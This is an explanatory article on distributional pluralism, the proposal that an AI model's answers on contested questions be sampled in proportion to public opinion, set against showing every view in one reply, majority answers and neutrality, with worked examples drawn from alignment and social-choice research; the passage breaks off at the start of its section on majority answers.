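# Distributional pluralism: should an AI model's answers be sampled in proportion to public opinion?

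## What it means for a model's answers to match a population

Distributional pluralism is the proposal that, when people disagree on a question, an AI model should give each answer, across many conversations, as often as people in a chosen population hold it. If 60% of them hold a view, the model gives that view 60% of the time. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) defined the term in *Position* as part of pluralistic alignment, their name for the effort to build AI systems that serve people with differing values instead of fitting every system to one averaged set of preferences. The issue matters more for chat assistants than for human advisers because one model talks to so many people. A columnist who thinks eating meat is wrong is one voice among many, but an assistant that gives this answer may give it to everybody who asks.

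Suppose a survey asks the adults of a country whether it is wrong to eat meat, and 60% say no, 30% say it is wrong only if the animal had a bad life, and 10% say it is always wrong. This question is contested, meaning that informed people disagree about it and nobody can conclusively verify any of the answers. If 1,000 people then ask a chat assistant the same question, the answers they get depend on how its developer designed it.

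| Design | What the 1,000 users read |
|---|---|
| Most popular answer every time | All 1,000 read that eating meat is not wrong. |
| Proportional sampling | About 600 read that it is not wrong, about 300 that it depends on the animal's life, and about 100 that it is always wrong. |
| All three views in one reply | All 1,000 read the same text, which sets out the three positions and the reasons for each. |
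| No side taken | All 1,000 read that people must judge this for themselves, perhaps with an offer to explain the arguments. |

Proportional sampling means drawing each reply at random, with probabilities equal to the population's shares. The counts in that row are therefore approximate. With 1,000 users, the majority answer would usually appear within about 30 of 600 times. Any two users would receive different answers 54% of the time. Yet six users in ten would read the same answer as under the most-popular-answer design, and they could tell which design they were using only by comparing answers across many users.

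### How a model comes to give one reply and not another

Proportional sampling sounds like an odd thing to bolt onto a machine, but language models already work by drawing lots. A model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

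P(y|x) = P(y₁|x) × P(y₂|x, y₁) × P(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training these models, defines a policy as a probability distribution over a model's possible replies to a prompt. The term does not refer here to a company's content rules.

Many differently worded replies express the answer "no, it isn't wrong". The probability that the model gives this answer is the sum of the probabilities of all those replies. Distributional pluralism constrains this sum for each of the three answers, but not how the model words them.

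The method of drawing answers matters as much as the probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the software takes the most probable token at every step. If a model must reply with a single letter and assigns 60%, 30% and 10% to the letters for our three answers, greedy decoding gives the majority answer every time. A perfectly proportional policy then behaves like the most-popular-answer design. Intermediate settings are possible through a parameter called temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5, the 60/30/10 split becomes roughly 78/20/2, and the smallest group loses about four fifths of its share. A claim that a model matches a population is therefore a claim about the model together with its sampling settings.

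The probabilities come from training. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Sorensen and colleagues point out that if many writers answered a question in that text, this training pushes the model towards giving each answer about as often as they did. These writers are people who write on the internet, not the public of any country. But a model fresh from this stage makes a poor assistant. In Lambert's example, the raw version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar.

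Hence the further stages known as post-training, of which reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the best known. Lambert describes it in three steps. Developers train the model to follow questions and instructions. They collect people's judgements about which of several replies is better, and use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a score. Then they adjust the language model so that its replies score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started:

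maximise (expected reward) − β × (distance from the starting policy)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. This objective contains no term for how many people hold each answer. Suppose a question has two answers, the model starts out giving each half of the time, and 60% of raters prefer the first. The standard reward model then scores the first answer about 0.41 higher than the second. With β at 0.1, the policy that maximises the objective gives the first answer 98% of the time. From that even start, the policy would match the raters' 60/40 split only if β were 1.

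Lambert notes that RLHF is now only one part of post-training, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. How much variety real models lose in these stages has to be measured. The calculation shows only that we should not expect the standard recipe to preserve a population's shares by itself.

### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues set the distributional form beside two others, and people who argue about pluralism in AI often have different ones in mind.

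Overton pluralism means that a single reply sets out all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Under this definition, an answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. Developers may add further restrictions, for instance on grounds of safety. The all-views design in the table is Overton pluralism if all three answers are reasonable. Someone has to decide whether one person in ten is a significant swath.

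A model has steerable pluralism if it faithfully adopts a perspective when asked to. For example, it should reason about meat as Jains do when asked to answer as a Jain, and it should adopt a cattle farmer's perspective equally well. The number of Jains or cattle farmers doesn't matter.

A model is distributionally pluralistic if, for a given prompt, it is "as likely to provide response y as the reference population", the group of people whose opinions the model is meant to match. For example, if 70% of the population holds an opinion, the model generates that opinion 70% of the time (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*).

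A survey of the field from October 2026, by Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, writes the condition as

P_M(y|x, g) ≈ P_H(y|x, g)

where x is the question, y an answer and g the reference group. The left side is the probability that the model gives the answer, and the right side is the share of people in the group who give it. Where the group is understood, one can drop g and write P_M(y|x) ≈ P_H(y|x). For the meat question the right side is the list 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, which is the target distribution. Wu and Bodhwani stress that the target is itself an estimate, since it comes from a sample of people and carries the sample's error.

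Matching a population is a stricter condition than giving varied answers. A model that gave each of the three answers a third of the time would look diverse, but it would more than triple the smallest group's share. If 98% of a population agreed on an answer, a model that gave that answer nearly every time would meet the condition.

A model can satisfy one form of pluralism without satisfying the others. An assistant that always lists the three views on meat satisfies Overton pluralism but not distributional pluralism, because hardly any survey respondents answer by listing all three. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the two forms may conflict and that a single model may be unable to satisfy every definition.

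They wanted the distributional form for simulating populations, trying out surveys before fielding them, and studying the internet as a cultural artefact. They doubt that it suits settings such as customer support, where a company wants tight control over what the model says. Their definition also allows using it to decide what an assistant tells an ordinary person who asks about meat, but their stated purposes are not a reason to do this.

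### One seat or several

The reason comes from an older idea, proportional representation. If the people in our survey elected a committee of ten, it could have six members who see nothing wrong with meat, three who care how the animal lived, and one who opposes eating it. They couldn't divide a presidency this way, because only one person can hold the office.

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) shows the same thing with statements in place of politicians. It uses a language model to turn written opinions from n people into a slate of k statements that represents them. Each person is matched to one statement, with about the same number of people per statement. The guarantee is roughly that, in any group of at least n/k people who share a view strongly enough, at least one person is matched to a statement they like at least as much as one the whole group could have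 agreed on.

In a trial, researchers collected opinions from 100 US residents on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, and condensed them into a slate of five statements. They then asked a new sample of 100 people whether any statement on the slate captured their view. 75% said that one did so "perfectly", and another 18% said "mostly". Earlier work of this kind looked for a single consensus statement, whereas a slate can include statements that contradict each other.

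Suppose the guarantee applies to 100 people who split 60/30/10 on eating meat, with the group of 10 being its committed opponents. With ten statements, a group needs ten members to have a claim to one, so the opponents get a statement. With five statements, a group needs twenty members, and the opponents lose their claim. With one statement, a group needs all 100. Unless some compromise would satisfy everybody, the guarantee then permits any answer, from the majority's to the smallest group's, so proportionality gives no guidance on choosing a single statement.

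A chat reply that commits to one answer is like an election for a single seat, which can't be shared proportionally. But an assistant gives many replies, and if each counts as a seat, they can be shared among the different views. Of 1,000 replies, 600 can go to the majority's answer, 300 to the middle position and 100 to the opponents of meat. Drawing each reply at random in these proportions gets close to this split without conversations having to keep track of one another. Voting theorists use the name random dictatorship for the rule that adopts the first choice of a randomly picked voter. The proposal therefore follows from applying proportional representation across replies while allowing only one answer in each, though it looks strange from inside a single conversation.

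That refusal matters a lot, though. In a follow-up that shares the main title *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia replace the fixed number of statements with a word budget for the whole slate. They want x% of the slate, roughly speaking, to represent x% of the people. In one example, nine people hold one opinion and a tenth holds the opposite. A slate with one statement for each opinion, both the same length, meets a weaker standard of fairness, but they consider it potentially very misleading because both opinions take up the same space. Their stronger standard gives nine tenths of the words to the opinion held by nine people.

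A single chat reply can follow the same rule. A 100-word reply on meat could give 60 words to the majority's view, 30 to the middle position and 10 to the last, so that every user sees the views in proportion. Proportionality therefore requires many replies only when each reply gives one answer. Some replies must give one answer, as when a user wants a yes or a no, or when an agent has to order either the beef or the lentils for a user. Sorensen and colleagues concede that Overton pluralism needs long replies and that short answers may call for another form of pluralism. Where a reply has room for all three views, a defender of proportional sampling needs to explain why the user should see only one.

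### Predicting, reporting and speaking

This literature tends to use the same name for three activities. A model can *predict* what people think, for example by estimating that 60% of adults see nothing wrong with eating meat. It can *report* that estimate to a user, for example by saying "most people here think it is fine, though one in ten think it is always wrong". Or it can *speak* as a randomly chosen member of the public would, telling one user that eating meat is fine and the next that it is not.

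A model can predict a population's opinions, report them, or speak by randomly sampling its own answers in proportion to them. A prediction is a factual claim that a survey can show to be wrong. In a report, the model passes that claim on, and it can give every user the same report. Only speaking involves random sampling, and it alone is distributional pluralism in the sense that matters for a model's own answers. Readers can't tell from the label alone which of these a paper is about. For example, *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) presents a method for estimating a population's opinions from its demographic make-up, which is prediction.

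A model can describe a distribution accurately and still not answer in proportion to it. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told a model the exact chance that a biased coin would land heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities it assigned to "H" and "T" were far from the odds in the prompt. The same model came much closer when asked to state the odds or write out thirty flips in a row. Similarly, models described a group's survey opinions more accurately than they sampled from them.

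Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) measured this mismatch in *Speak vs. Know*. They asked three openly available models about the opinions of particular national groups and compared the percentages each model wrote with the probabilities it gave to the answer options. The two methods gave different most likely answers on 37% of questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. For example, a model might write that most people in a country oppose something, but express support for it when told to reply as a typical member of that country. The questions were multiple-choice and the prompt named the group, so the figure may not hold for ordinary conversation.

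A model's stage of training seems to affect how well its answers match a population. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after post-training on questions about the economy, which the models answered in free text, as if in an interview. The models without post-training were better at producing a spread of individual answers that resembled the public's, while the post-trained versions, which are the kind people chat with, were generally better at stating what percentage of the public held each view. The researchers suggest that post-training may fix a single character, the helpful assistant, who must then impersonate everybody else. They also allow that it may simply make outputs less varied.

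Even so, an assistant that predicts public opinion well could be made to answer in proportion to it. The model would estimate the share of people who hold each answer, and ordinary software would pick an answer at random, weighted by those shares, and instruct the model to argue for it. Meister and colleagues mention feeding a model's stated percentages into an external sampler of this sort. As long as the model followed the instruction, its replies would match the estimated shares whatever its own probabilities were, and any remaining error in the proportions would come from the estimate.

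## The case for answering in proportion to public opinion

Supporters can offer three reasons to prefer an assistant that answers in proportion to public opinion: each person should have the same influence on its answers, nobody should lose every time, and one machine shouldn't repeat one opinion to millions of people. The first two come from democratic theory, where people have argued for decades about making decisions by lot.

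### Voting by lottery

*Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting* (Amar, 1984) describes an election in which citizens vote in local districts as they do now, but officials then draw one ballot at random in each district and give the seat to the candidate named on it. A candidate with 60% of the vote would have a 60% chance of winning. Luck could decide any single seat, but it would even out over a whole legislature, so a minority of 40% would fill about 40% of the seats, even if its members lived so scattered that they formed a majority nowhere. As long as the districts had equal numbers of voters, politicians couldn't change that expected share by redrawing district boundaries.

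Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, applies the lottery to group decisions. Suppose three quarters of a society care only about saving money, and one quarter will pay for clean air and trees. They face four decisions that set cost against beauty. Under majority rule, the savers win all four. Tossing a coin for each decision gives each side two wins on average, which is too many for a quarter of the population. Drawing one person's vote at random for each decision gives the savers three wins on average and the others one. Saunders argues that this is still democratic, because the result depends on how people vote and everyone has the same chance of casting the deciding vote. He also thinks it is fairer than majority rule when the same people would otherwise lose every time.

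The lottery satisfies fewer wishes in total than majority rule does. Saunders gives the example of eight people who split five to three on each of eight decisions. Under majority rule, five people get their way eight times and three never do, for a total of 40 satisfied wishes. If each side decides a number of cases proportional to its size, the five get their way five times and the three get their way three times, for a total of 34.

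The same trade-off appears with the last section's question of whether it is wrong to eat meat, on which the public split 60/30/10. If an assistant always gives the majority's answer, 60% of users always read their own opinion and 40% never do. Under proportional sampling, people who see nothing wrong with eating meat read their own opinion 60% of the time, the middle group 30% of the time, and opponents 10% of the time. Averaged over all users, the share of replies that match the reader's view falls from 60% to 46%, but every group reads its own opinion some of the time.

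Saunders and Amar also favor the lottery for its incentives. Under majority rule, a side with a safe majority has no reason to seek more support, whereas in a lottery every extra vote improves a side's odds. A group that only appears to have support would benefit in the same way. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) notes that repeating the lottery makes it resemble taking turns, since in the long run everybody gets to choose for the group.

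### From choosing lawmakers to answering questions

Amar rejected lotteries for two kinds of choice that resemble answering a question, one of which was electing a governor. If 2% of voters back eccentrics, a legislature of fifty can function with the one eccentric who gets in, but an eccentric governor could paralyse a state. An assistant's many replies may be like legislative seats, but to the person reading it, a single reply is more like a governorship. Averaging over many replies makes the lottery safe for the public, but it doesn't protect a user who acts on an unusual answer.

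He also opposed lotteries for votes on individual bills. The losers could resubmit their proposal the next day and hope for a better draw, so the law might keep changing. The problem is worse for chat assistants, because asking again takes seconds. If each attempt triggers a fresh draw, a user who wants to read that eating meat is always wrong has a better than even chance of success within seven attempts. Elections avoid the problem because they happen at fixed intervals, and a developer could imitate this by storing one draw for each user and question.

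A more serious difference is that Amar's lawmakers meet after the draw, argue with one another, and pass laws by majority vote. Part of the lottery's appeal for him is that members of a minority get colleagues who have to deal with them. Proportional sampling represents minority views as the lottery does, but without the debate or the vote. A user who reads that meat is fine doesn't hear from the user who read the opposite. Amar's argument is therefore much weaker when applied to a model's answers.

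Readers who disagree with an assistant's answer can also ignore it, whereas people who voted against a law must still obey it, so an unlucky draw does less damage than it would in politics. For the same reason, however, minorities suffer less when the assistant always sides with the majority, so they have less need of a lottery.

Saunders's version transfers more easily to AI models because it was always about decisions, but he limits it too. He thinks lotteries suit conflicts of interest in which no option is terrible, and that they are easier to justify when the stakes are small and people trust one another, as when friends choose a restaurant. He wouldn't use them for factual disputes, such as the height of Everest. He doesn't count moral questions as factual in this sense, although he believes they have right and wrong answers.

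According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if a question has a right answer and each voter is more likely than not to find it, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter. So someone who wants the right answer should follow the majority instead of drawing one voter's opinion. Saunders replies that these conditions may not hold for most political decisions, and that there may be several reasonable ways to weigh values such as justice and mercy. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised a different objection, that a community shouldn't divide up questions of principle in this way.

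Saunders's most demanding condition is a persistent minority. If people are in the majority on some questions and the minority on others, he thinks majority rule may well be better, since it satisfies more people. A defender of proportional sampling therefore has to show that an assistant would disappoint the same people on question after question. Sorensen and colleagues cite some evidence of a lasting tilt, from studies in which many language models lean towards male, White, American, liberal and wealthy perspectives. But those are not the views of a majority, so an assistant that always gave the public's most popular answer would already correct part of the tilt.

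### One opinion repeated to millions

One argument for proportional answers is based on scale, since many people may use the same assistant. Sorensen and colleagues contend that AI systems should reflect and support the diversity of human values. They also cite research on "algorithmic monocultures", which finds that outcomes become less fair when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. For opinions, the worry is that an assistant that gives everyone the majority's answer will lead more people to adopt it.

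Suppose 60% of people hold one view about meat and 40% disagree. Everyone asks an assistant about it once a year, the assistant always gives the majority's answer, and a tenth of those who disagree with the answer adopt it. In the first year, 4% of the population switches, and the majority grows to 64%. After ten years it is about 86%, although nobody has produced a new argument.

Under proportional sampling, the movements cancel. In the first year, 18% of the population are members of the majority who read the middle group's answer (0.6 × 0.3), and another 18% are members of the middle group who read the majority's answer (0.3 × 0.6). If a tenth of each switches, equal numbers move in each direction. The same holds for every other pair of groups, so on average the assistant doesn't change the share of people who hold each view.

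This is probably the best reason to want the property in an assistant, but it assumes that all the answers are equally persuasive to people who disagree with them. If one answer comes with better arguments, opinion will drift towards it, which may be good. An assistant that takes no side, or shows every user all three views, might also avoid shifting opinion. The calculation therefore favours proportional sampling only over designs that pick one answer for everybody.

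### When a sliver of support decides everything

The usual methods of training on human preferences are, in their simplest form, designs of that kind. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a question that has two answers, y₁ and y₂, and an almost evenly split public. A share of ½ + ε prefers y₁ and a share of ½ − ε prefers y₂, where ε is positive but arbitrarily small.

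Under RLHF, the reward model scores y₁ slightly higher because slightly more people prefer it. The policy with the highest expected score then outputs y₁ every time, however small the gap.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) replaces the scores with comparisons between answers. Two policies each propose an answer, a rater picks the one they prefer, and training looks for a policy that no rival can beat more than half the time. NLHF can produce a mixture of answers when preferences form a cycle, with most people preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. But a cycle needs at least three answers. With only y₁ and y₂, a policy that always gives y₁ beats any rival that sometimes gives y₂, because most people prefer y₁, so NLHF also gives y₁ every time.

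If ε falls from just above zero to just below it, the probabilities of the two answers switch from (1, 0) to (0, 1) under both methods, so every user gets the opposite answer because a handful of people changed their minds. A change in who happened to answer the survey could have the same effect. If the true split is 51/49 and a developer polls 1,000 people at random, the less popular answer will come out ahead about one time in four. A proportional model trained on the same poll would usually miss the true split by only a percentage point or two.

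The example makes RLHF look somewhat worse than it is in practice, because Kim and colleagues leave out the penalty for straying from the starting policy. With the penalty, the probability of the majority's answer rises gradually with the size of the majority, so training still exaggerates small majorities but doesn't always make the model give only their answer. If a model starts by giving each of two answers half of the time and the penalty's strength is 0.1, as in the last section's example, a 51/49 split among raters leads it to give the majority's answer about 60% of the time.

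### Random dictatorship as a standard

Kim and colleagues take random dictatorship as their ideal. Let wₖ be the share of people whose first choice is answer yₖ, and let π(yₖ) be the probability that the model gives it. Random dictatorship is the rule

π(yₖ) = wₖ for every answer.

This is distributional pluralism with first choices as the target distribution. Because a model may only come close, they define a weaker requirement called population-proportional alignment:

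π(yₖ) / wₖ ≥ α for every answer that somebody ranks first.

The number α is greater than 0 and at most 1. It is determined by the answer whose share of the model's replies is smallest relative to its share of public opinion. If a model splits its replies on meat 80/15/5 when the public splits 60/30/10, the majority's answer gets more than its public share and each of the others gets half, so α is 0.5. If the model always gives the majority's answer, the other ratios are zero, and the requirement fails for any α. An α of 1 requires an exact match, because both sets of shares add up to one and no answer can exceed its public share unless another falls short.

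Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, add two reasons to take random dictatorship seriously. First, nobody gains by misreporting their preferences, because a lie matters only if the lottery picks the liar, who then gets a worse result. Second, they prove that a developer can use one model instead of drawing at random from a separate model for each person. In their framework, where replies have measurable features that people value differently, a single model can give every person the same expected benefit as the lottery, either exactly or as closely as one likes. That benefit is averaged over all the questions users ask, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the model's answers to any particular question will be in proportion to public opinion.

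Random dictatorship can also be wasteful, because it ignores everything except first choices. If few people rank an answer first, the model will rarely give it, even if nearly everyone finds it acceptable. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) gives a simple bound on the loss. If a share p of people rank first the answer with the greatest total benefit, the lottery picks that answer with probability p. It therefore delivers at least p times the best possible total on average, as long as no answer does net harm. On the meat question, it delivers at least 60% of the best total if the majority's answer is the most beneficial, and at least 30% if the middle position is. The worst losses grow in proportion to the number of possible answers.

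### What comparisons leave out

The rule is also hard to apply to ordinary training data. RLHF data usually record which of two replies a person preferred, not which of all possible replies they liked best. Kim and colleagues show that no number of these comparisons is enough on its own to determine what share of people like each reply best.

Their proof uses two small electorates. For example, suppose people disagree about whether a government should spend extra money on hospitals, schools or police.

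| Electorate | Rankings | First-choice shares (hospitals / schools / police) |
|---|---|---|
| Town A | One third: hospitals, schools, police. One third: schools, hospitals, police. One third: police, hospitals, schools. | 33% / 33% / 33% |
| Town B | Two thirds: hospitals, schools, police. One third: police, schools, hospitals. | 67% / 0% / 33% |

In both towns, two thirds of people prefer hospitals to schools, two thirds prefer hospitals to police, and two thirds prefer schools to police. The comparison data are identical, yet a proportional model should answer "schools" a third of the time in Town A and never in Town B. A method that uses only the comparisons therefore cannot produce the right proportions for both towns.

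Opinion polls often avoid the problem by asking people for their first choice, but what developers already have in bulk is comparisons. The comparisons would also be enough if the answers lay along a line and everyone preferred answers nearer to their own. On the meat question, for instance, the people who prefer "not wrong" to the middle position would then be exactly those whose first choice is "not wrong". But the answers to many questions don't lie along a line.

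Kim and colleagues therefore estimate an upper limit for each answer's share. Everyone who ranks an answer first will prefer it in any comparison, so its share can't exceed its support in its worst head-to-head contest. They call this limit uᵢ and give each answer a probability proportional to it:

π(yᵢ) = uᵢ / (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_M)

where M is the number of answers. Suppose people's views on meat do lie along a line. The majority's answer then gets 60% in its worst contest, which is against the middle position. The middle position gets 40% in the same contest, and "always wrong" gets 10% in its own contest with the middle position. These limits add up to 1.1. Dividing by that total gives 55%, 36% and 9%, which is fairly close to the true 60/30/10. The sum of the limits also tells a developer how bad the error could be: α is at least 1 divided by the sum, or 0.91 here.

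The method does less well with the two towns. The limits are two thirds for hospitals and one third each for schools and police, so in both towns the model picks hospitals half the time and schools and police a quarter of the time each. In Town B, that means a quarter of its answers are schools, which nobody there ranks first. This satisfies the axiom, which only sets a minimum for answers that have supporters.

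The method recovers the shares exactly when there are only two answers, but with more, no method based on comparisons can guarantee an α above 2/M for every population. Suppose half the population ranks one answer first and the other half ranks it last, while all the other answers are evenly matched. Every comparison then splits 50/50, so the safest guess is to give each of the M answers a probability of 1/M. But half the population ranks that one answer first, so it gets only 2/M of its proportional share, or a fifth if there are ten answers.

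### A dial between the majority and everyone else

Some developers will want to favour the answer that wins a majority against every rival, which voting theorists call the Condorcet winner. No rule can always choose it and also satisfy population-proportional alignment. In a 60/40 split, always choosing the winner leaves 40% of people with nothing. Kim and colleagues offer an adjustable compromise, in which each answer's probability is proportional to

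uᵢ × exp(βuᵢ).

This β is different from the β in the RLHF penalty. Setting it to zero gives the proportional estimate, and raising it concentrates the replies on the answer with the highest limit. On the meat question, raising β from 0 to 10 changes the split from 55/36/9 to about 92/8/0.1.

They tested the method on film recommendations and on a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For films, they used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and simulated 100,000 comparisons in each of 50 runs. One language-model test asked for a favourite colour, with ten possible answers and 1,000 simulated raters. Two others used 52,000 general instructions and invented groups of raters who split 80/20. The groups disagreed in one test about whether answers should suit a primary-school pupil or a PhD student, and in the other about whether the tone should be friendly or unfriendly. For the language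 model, they compared their method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

| Task | Standard method: win rate | Standard method: α | Proportional method (β = 0): win rate | Proportional method (β = 0): α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films (RLHF) | 78% | 0 | 60% | 0.49 |
| Colours (DPO) | 86% | 0.00 | 62% | 0.09 |
| Level of expertise (DPO) | 77% | 0.13 | 76% | 0.14 |
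| Tone (DPO) | 85% | 0.38 | 84% | 0.50 |

The win rate is the chance that a rater prefers the method's choice to a baseline, which was a random film in the first task and the original model's reply in the others. For films, proportionality lowered the win rate by 18 points. NLHF had a win rate of 77%, about the same as RLHF, and also had an α of zero.

The language-model results are less encouraging. On colours, the most under-represented answer appeared about a tenth as often as it should have, even at the method's most proportional setting. The tests of expertise and tone involved only two kinds of reply. In theory the method should reach an α of 1 in that case, but it reached 0.14 and 0.50. Kim and colleagues used another model, GPT-4.1, to classify the replies in those tests, and they say its errors made the results less clear. They present the experiments as initial evidence that the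 method can scale. None of the tasks involved a moral or political question.

### How far its supporters go

None of these writers defends proportional sampling as the default for a general-purpose assistant. Sorensen and colleagues wanted it for simulating and studying populations. They ask whose opinions a general system such as ChatGPT should match, but don't answer. They also point out that for many open-ended questions, nobody has data on how often people give each reply.

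They also worry about harmful opinions, since a proportional model would give harmful answers at the rate people hold those views. They suggest a reasonableness window, which removes some answers before sampling. Amar had proposed a cruder filter for elections, which excluded candidates with less than about 1% of the vote. He wanted to stop people from voting for themselves in the hope of winning office, but he didn't want to silence eccentrics.

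Wojtowicz and colleagues treat random dictatorship as one of several possible rules, including some that maximise total welfare while capping the harm to any person or group. Kim and colleagues come closest to defending proportional answers in general. They offer their method as an alternative to RLHF and NLHF, and call a model potentially biased if all its replies favour one side of a divided public. But they don't discuss whether a person who asks for moral advice should receive a randomly drawn answer, and in their own tests an unlucky draw would leave the user with little worse than a dull film or an unfriendly reply.

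## The rival views: show the range, settle on one answer, or take no side

A developer who rejects proportional sampling still has to decide how the assistant should answer 1,000 users who ask whether it is wrong to eat meat. The assistant could set out all three positions in every reply, give everyone one answer that the public has in some sense chosen, or take no side. Each option has serious defenders, and the published rules of two large developers call for both showing the range of views and staying neutral.

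### Every view in every reply

Overton pluralism, in which a single reply sets out all the reasonable answers, probably helps the individual user most. Someone who asks about eating meat reads why most people see nothing wrong with it, why others care how the animal lived, and why a few oppose it altogether. Under proportional sampling, the same person reads only one of these views and may never learn about the other two. Sorensen and colleagues add that considering several judgements encourages people to deliberate rather than judge immediately.

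Models may already be moving toward giving several views in one answer. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, re-examined earlier reports that models give less varied answers once developers have turned them into assistants. On open-ended questions, they found that the apparent loss arises largely because assistants leave out irrelevant and unhelpful text and write longer replies, each covering what the raw model would have spread over several. The same shift appeared whether developers retrained the raw model or only prompted it. So if a raw model would have given the three views on meat in three separate replies, the assistant is more likely to put them all in one.

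That result compares an assistant with the raw model it came from, but an assistant could summarise everything the raw model would have written and still miss what people believe. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared assistants with people, recruiting 1,209 US participants to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party.

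They used 60 questions about values and politics, and each participant worked on three. For each question, participants wrote a short answer of their own, then read replies from eight language models and rated how far each one represented their perspective, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully"). They also voted on at least ten answers by other participants. The researchers used these votes to sort people into groups that agreed and disagreed with the same statements, and treated each group as holding one view. A reply covers a view if the people in that group give it an average rating of at least 4. The score for a reply is then

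coverage = (views the reply covers) / (all views people hold on the question)

and a model's overall score is its average over the 60 questions.

This score treats a view held by 5% of people the same as one held by 60%, so the researchers also calculated a version that weights each view by the share of people who hold it. On gun control, for example, they found six views. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws, and about 5% held a mixed position that accepted regulation but affirmed the right to bear arms. A reply that covered only these two views would score 2/6, or 0.33, unweighted and about 0.66 weighted.

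| | Coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (highest of the eight) | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3-27B (lowest) | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Views that at least one of the eight covered | 0.69 | 0.77 |

On average, a reply failed to represent about three in five views, according to the people who held them. Nearly a third of the views were not adequately represented by any of the eight models. Popular views fared better, so the weighted scores are higher. Coverage was lower, between 0.22 and 0.36, on the 15 questions from an earlier study of political slant.

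Newer models may do better. All eight models had come out by the spring of 2025, and OpenAI has since retired two of them, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, from ChatGPT. The score also depends on how well represented participants feel. A participant whose view gets one sentence among five may not feel "mostly represented", even if the sentence is accurate. Poole-Dayan and colleagues leave to future work how length and hedging affect the ratings.

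To avoid recruiting new participants for every model, they also tested whether another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could predict the ratings. It ranked the eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.88. But its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.66 points on average, hardly better than the 0.70-point error from assuming that people will rate a reply about as they rated the other seven. The predictions may be good enough to choose between models, but not to tell whether a particular group feels left out. Developers who want to train models for coverage, as the title of *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes, would need an automatic measure like this.

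A model could also raise its coverage by listing every opinion it can produce. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with validity, the share of the views in a reply that people support or regard as defensible. If a reply on meat gives the public's three positions and adds a fourth that nobody supports or regards as defensible, its coverage is 1 and its validity is 0.75. A reply that gives only the majority's answer has a coverage of one third and a validity of 1.

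Proportional sampling scores badly on coverage when each reply is judged alone, because a reply contains only one of the three views. Over 1,000 replies, it covers all three. The right measure depends on whether the aim is to inform each user or to have every view appear somewhere.

### False balance, and saying how many people agree

Sorensen and colleagues warn that Overton pluralism can produce false balance if developers define the range of reasonable answers badly. A familiar example is a reply that gives a discredited theory as much space as a well-supported one. A developer can avoid this by leaving the theory out or having the model explain that the evidence is against it.

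No evidence settles which of the three answers to the meat question is right, but giving them equal space can still mislead readers about how many people agree with each. If every answer gets one paragraph, a reader with no other information might conclude that a third of the public thinks eating meat is always wrong, when only a tenth does.

The reply can give the numbers in one sentence: "About six in ten adults here see nothing wrong with eating meat, three in ten object if the animal had a bad life, and one in ten think it is always wrong." The model is then reporting public opinion instead of speaking as a random member of the public. Every user sees the whole target distribution, whereas under proportional sampling a user would have to collect hundreds of replies to work it out. The model can also give the survey's date and margin of error, which a randomly drawn answer can't convey.

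Defenders of proportional sampling struggle to explain why a model shouldn't instead state what share of the public holds each view, because both designs need the same survey data. If a developer knows the shares well enough to sample from them, the model can state them. Without survey data, neither design works, and a model that invents a percentage does more harm than one that gives none.

Stating the shares also has a drawback, because some readers will treat popularity as a reason to agree. If, over a year, a tenth of the people who disagree with the majority switched sides after reading "six in ten", the majority would grow from 60% to 64%, just as it would if the assistant gave everyone the majority's answer. Readers who see the arguments for all three positions may be less easily swayed than readers who see one verdict, but that is a guess.

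### One answer for everybody

Democracies usually settle disagreements by majority vote, and an assistant could similarly give the majority's answer. On the meat question, 60% of users would get an answer that matches their own view, compared with 46% under proportional sampling. Everyone would get the same answer, so critics could examine and argue with one known position.

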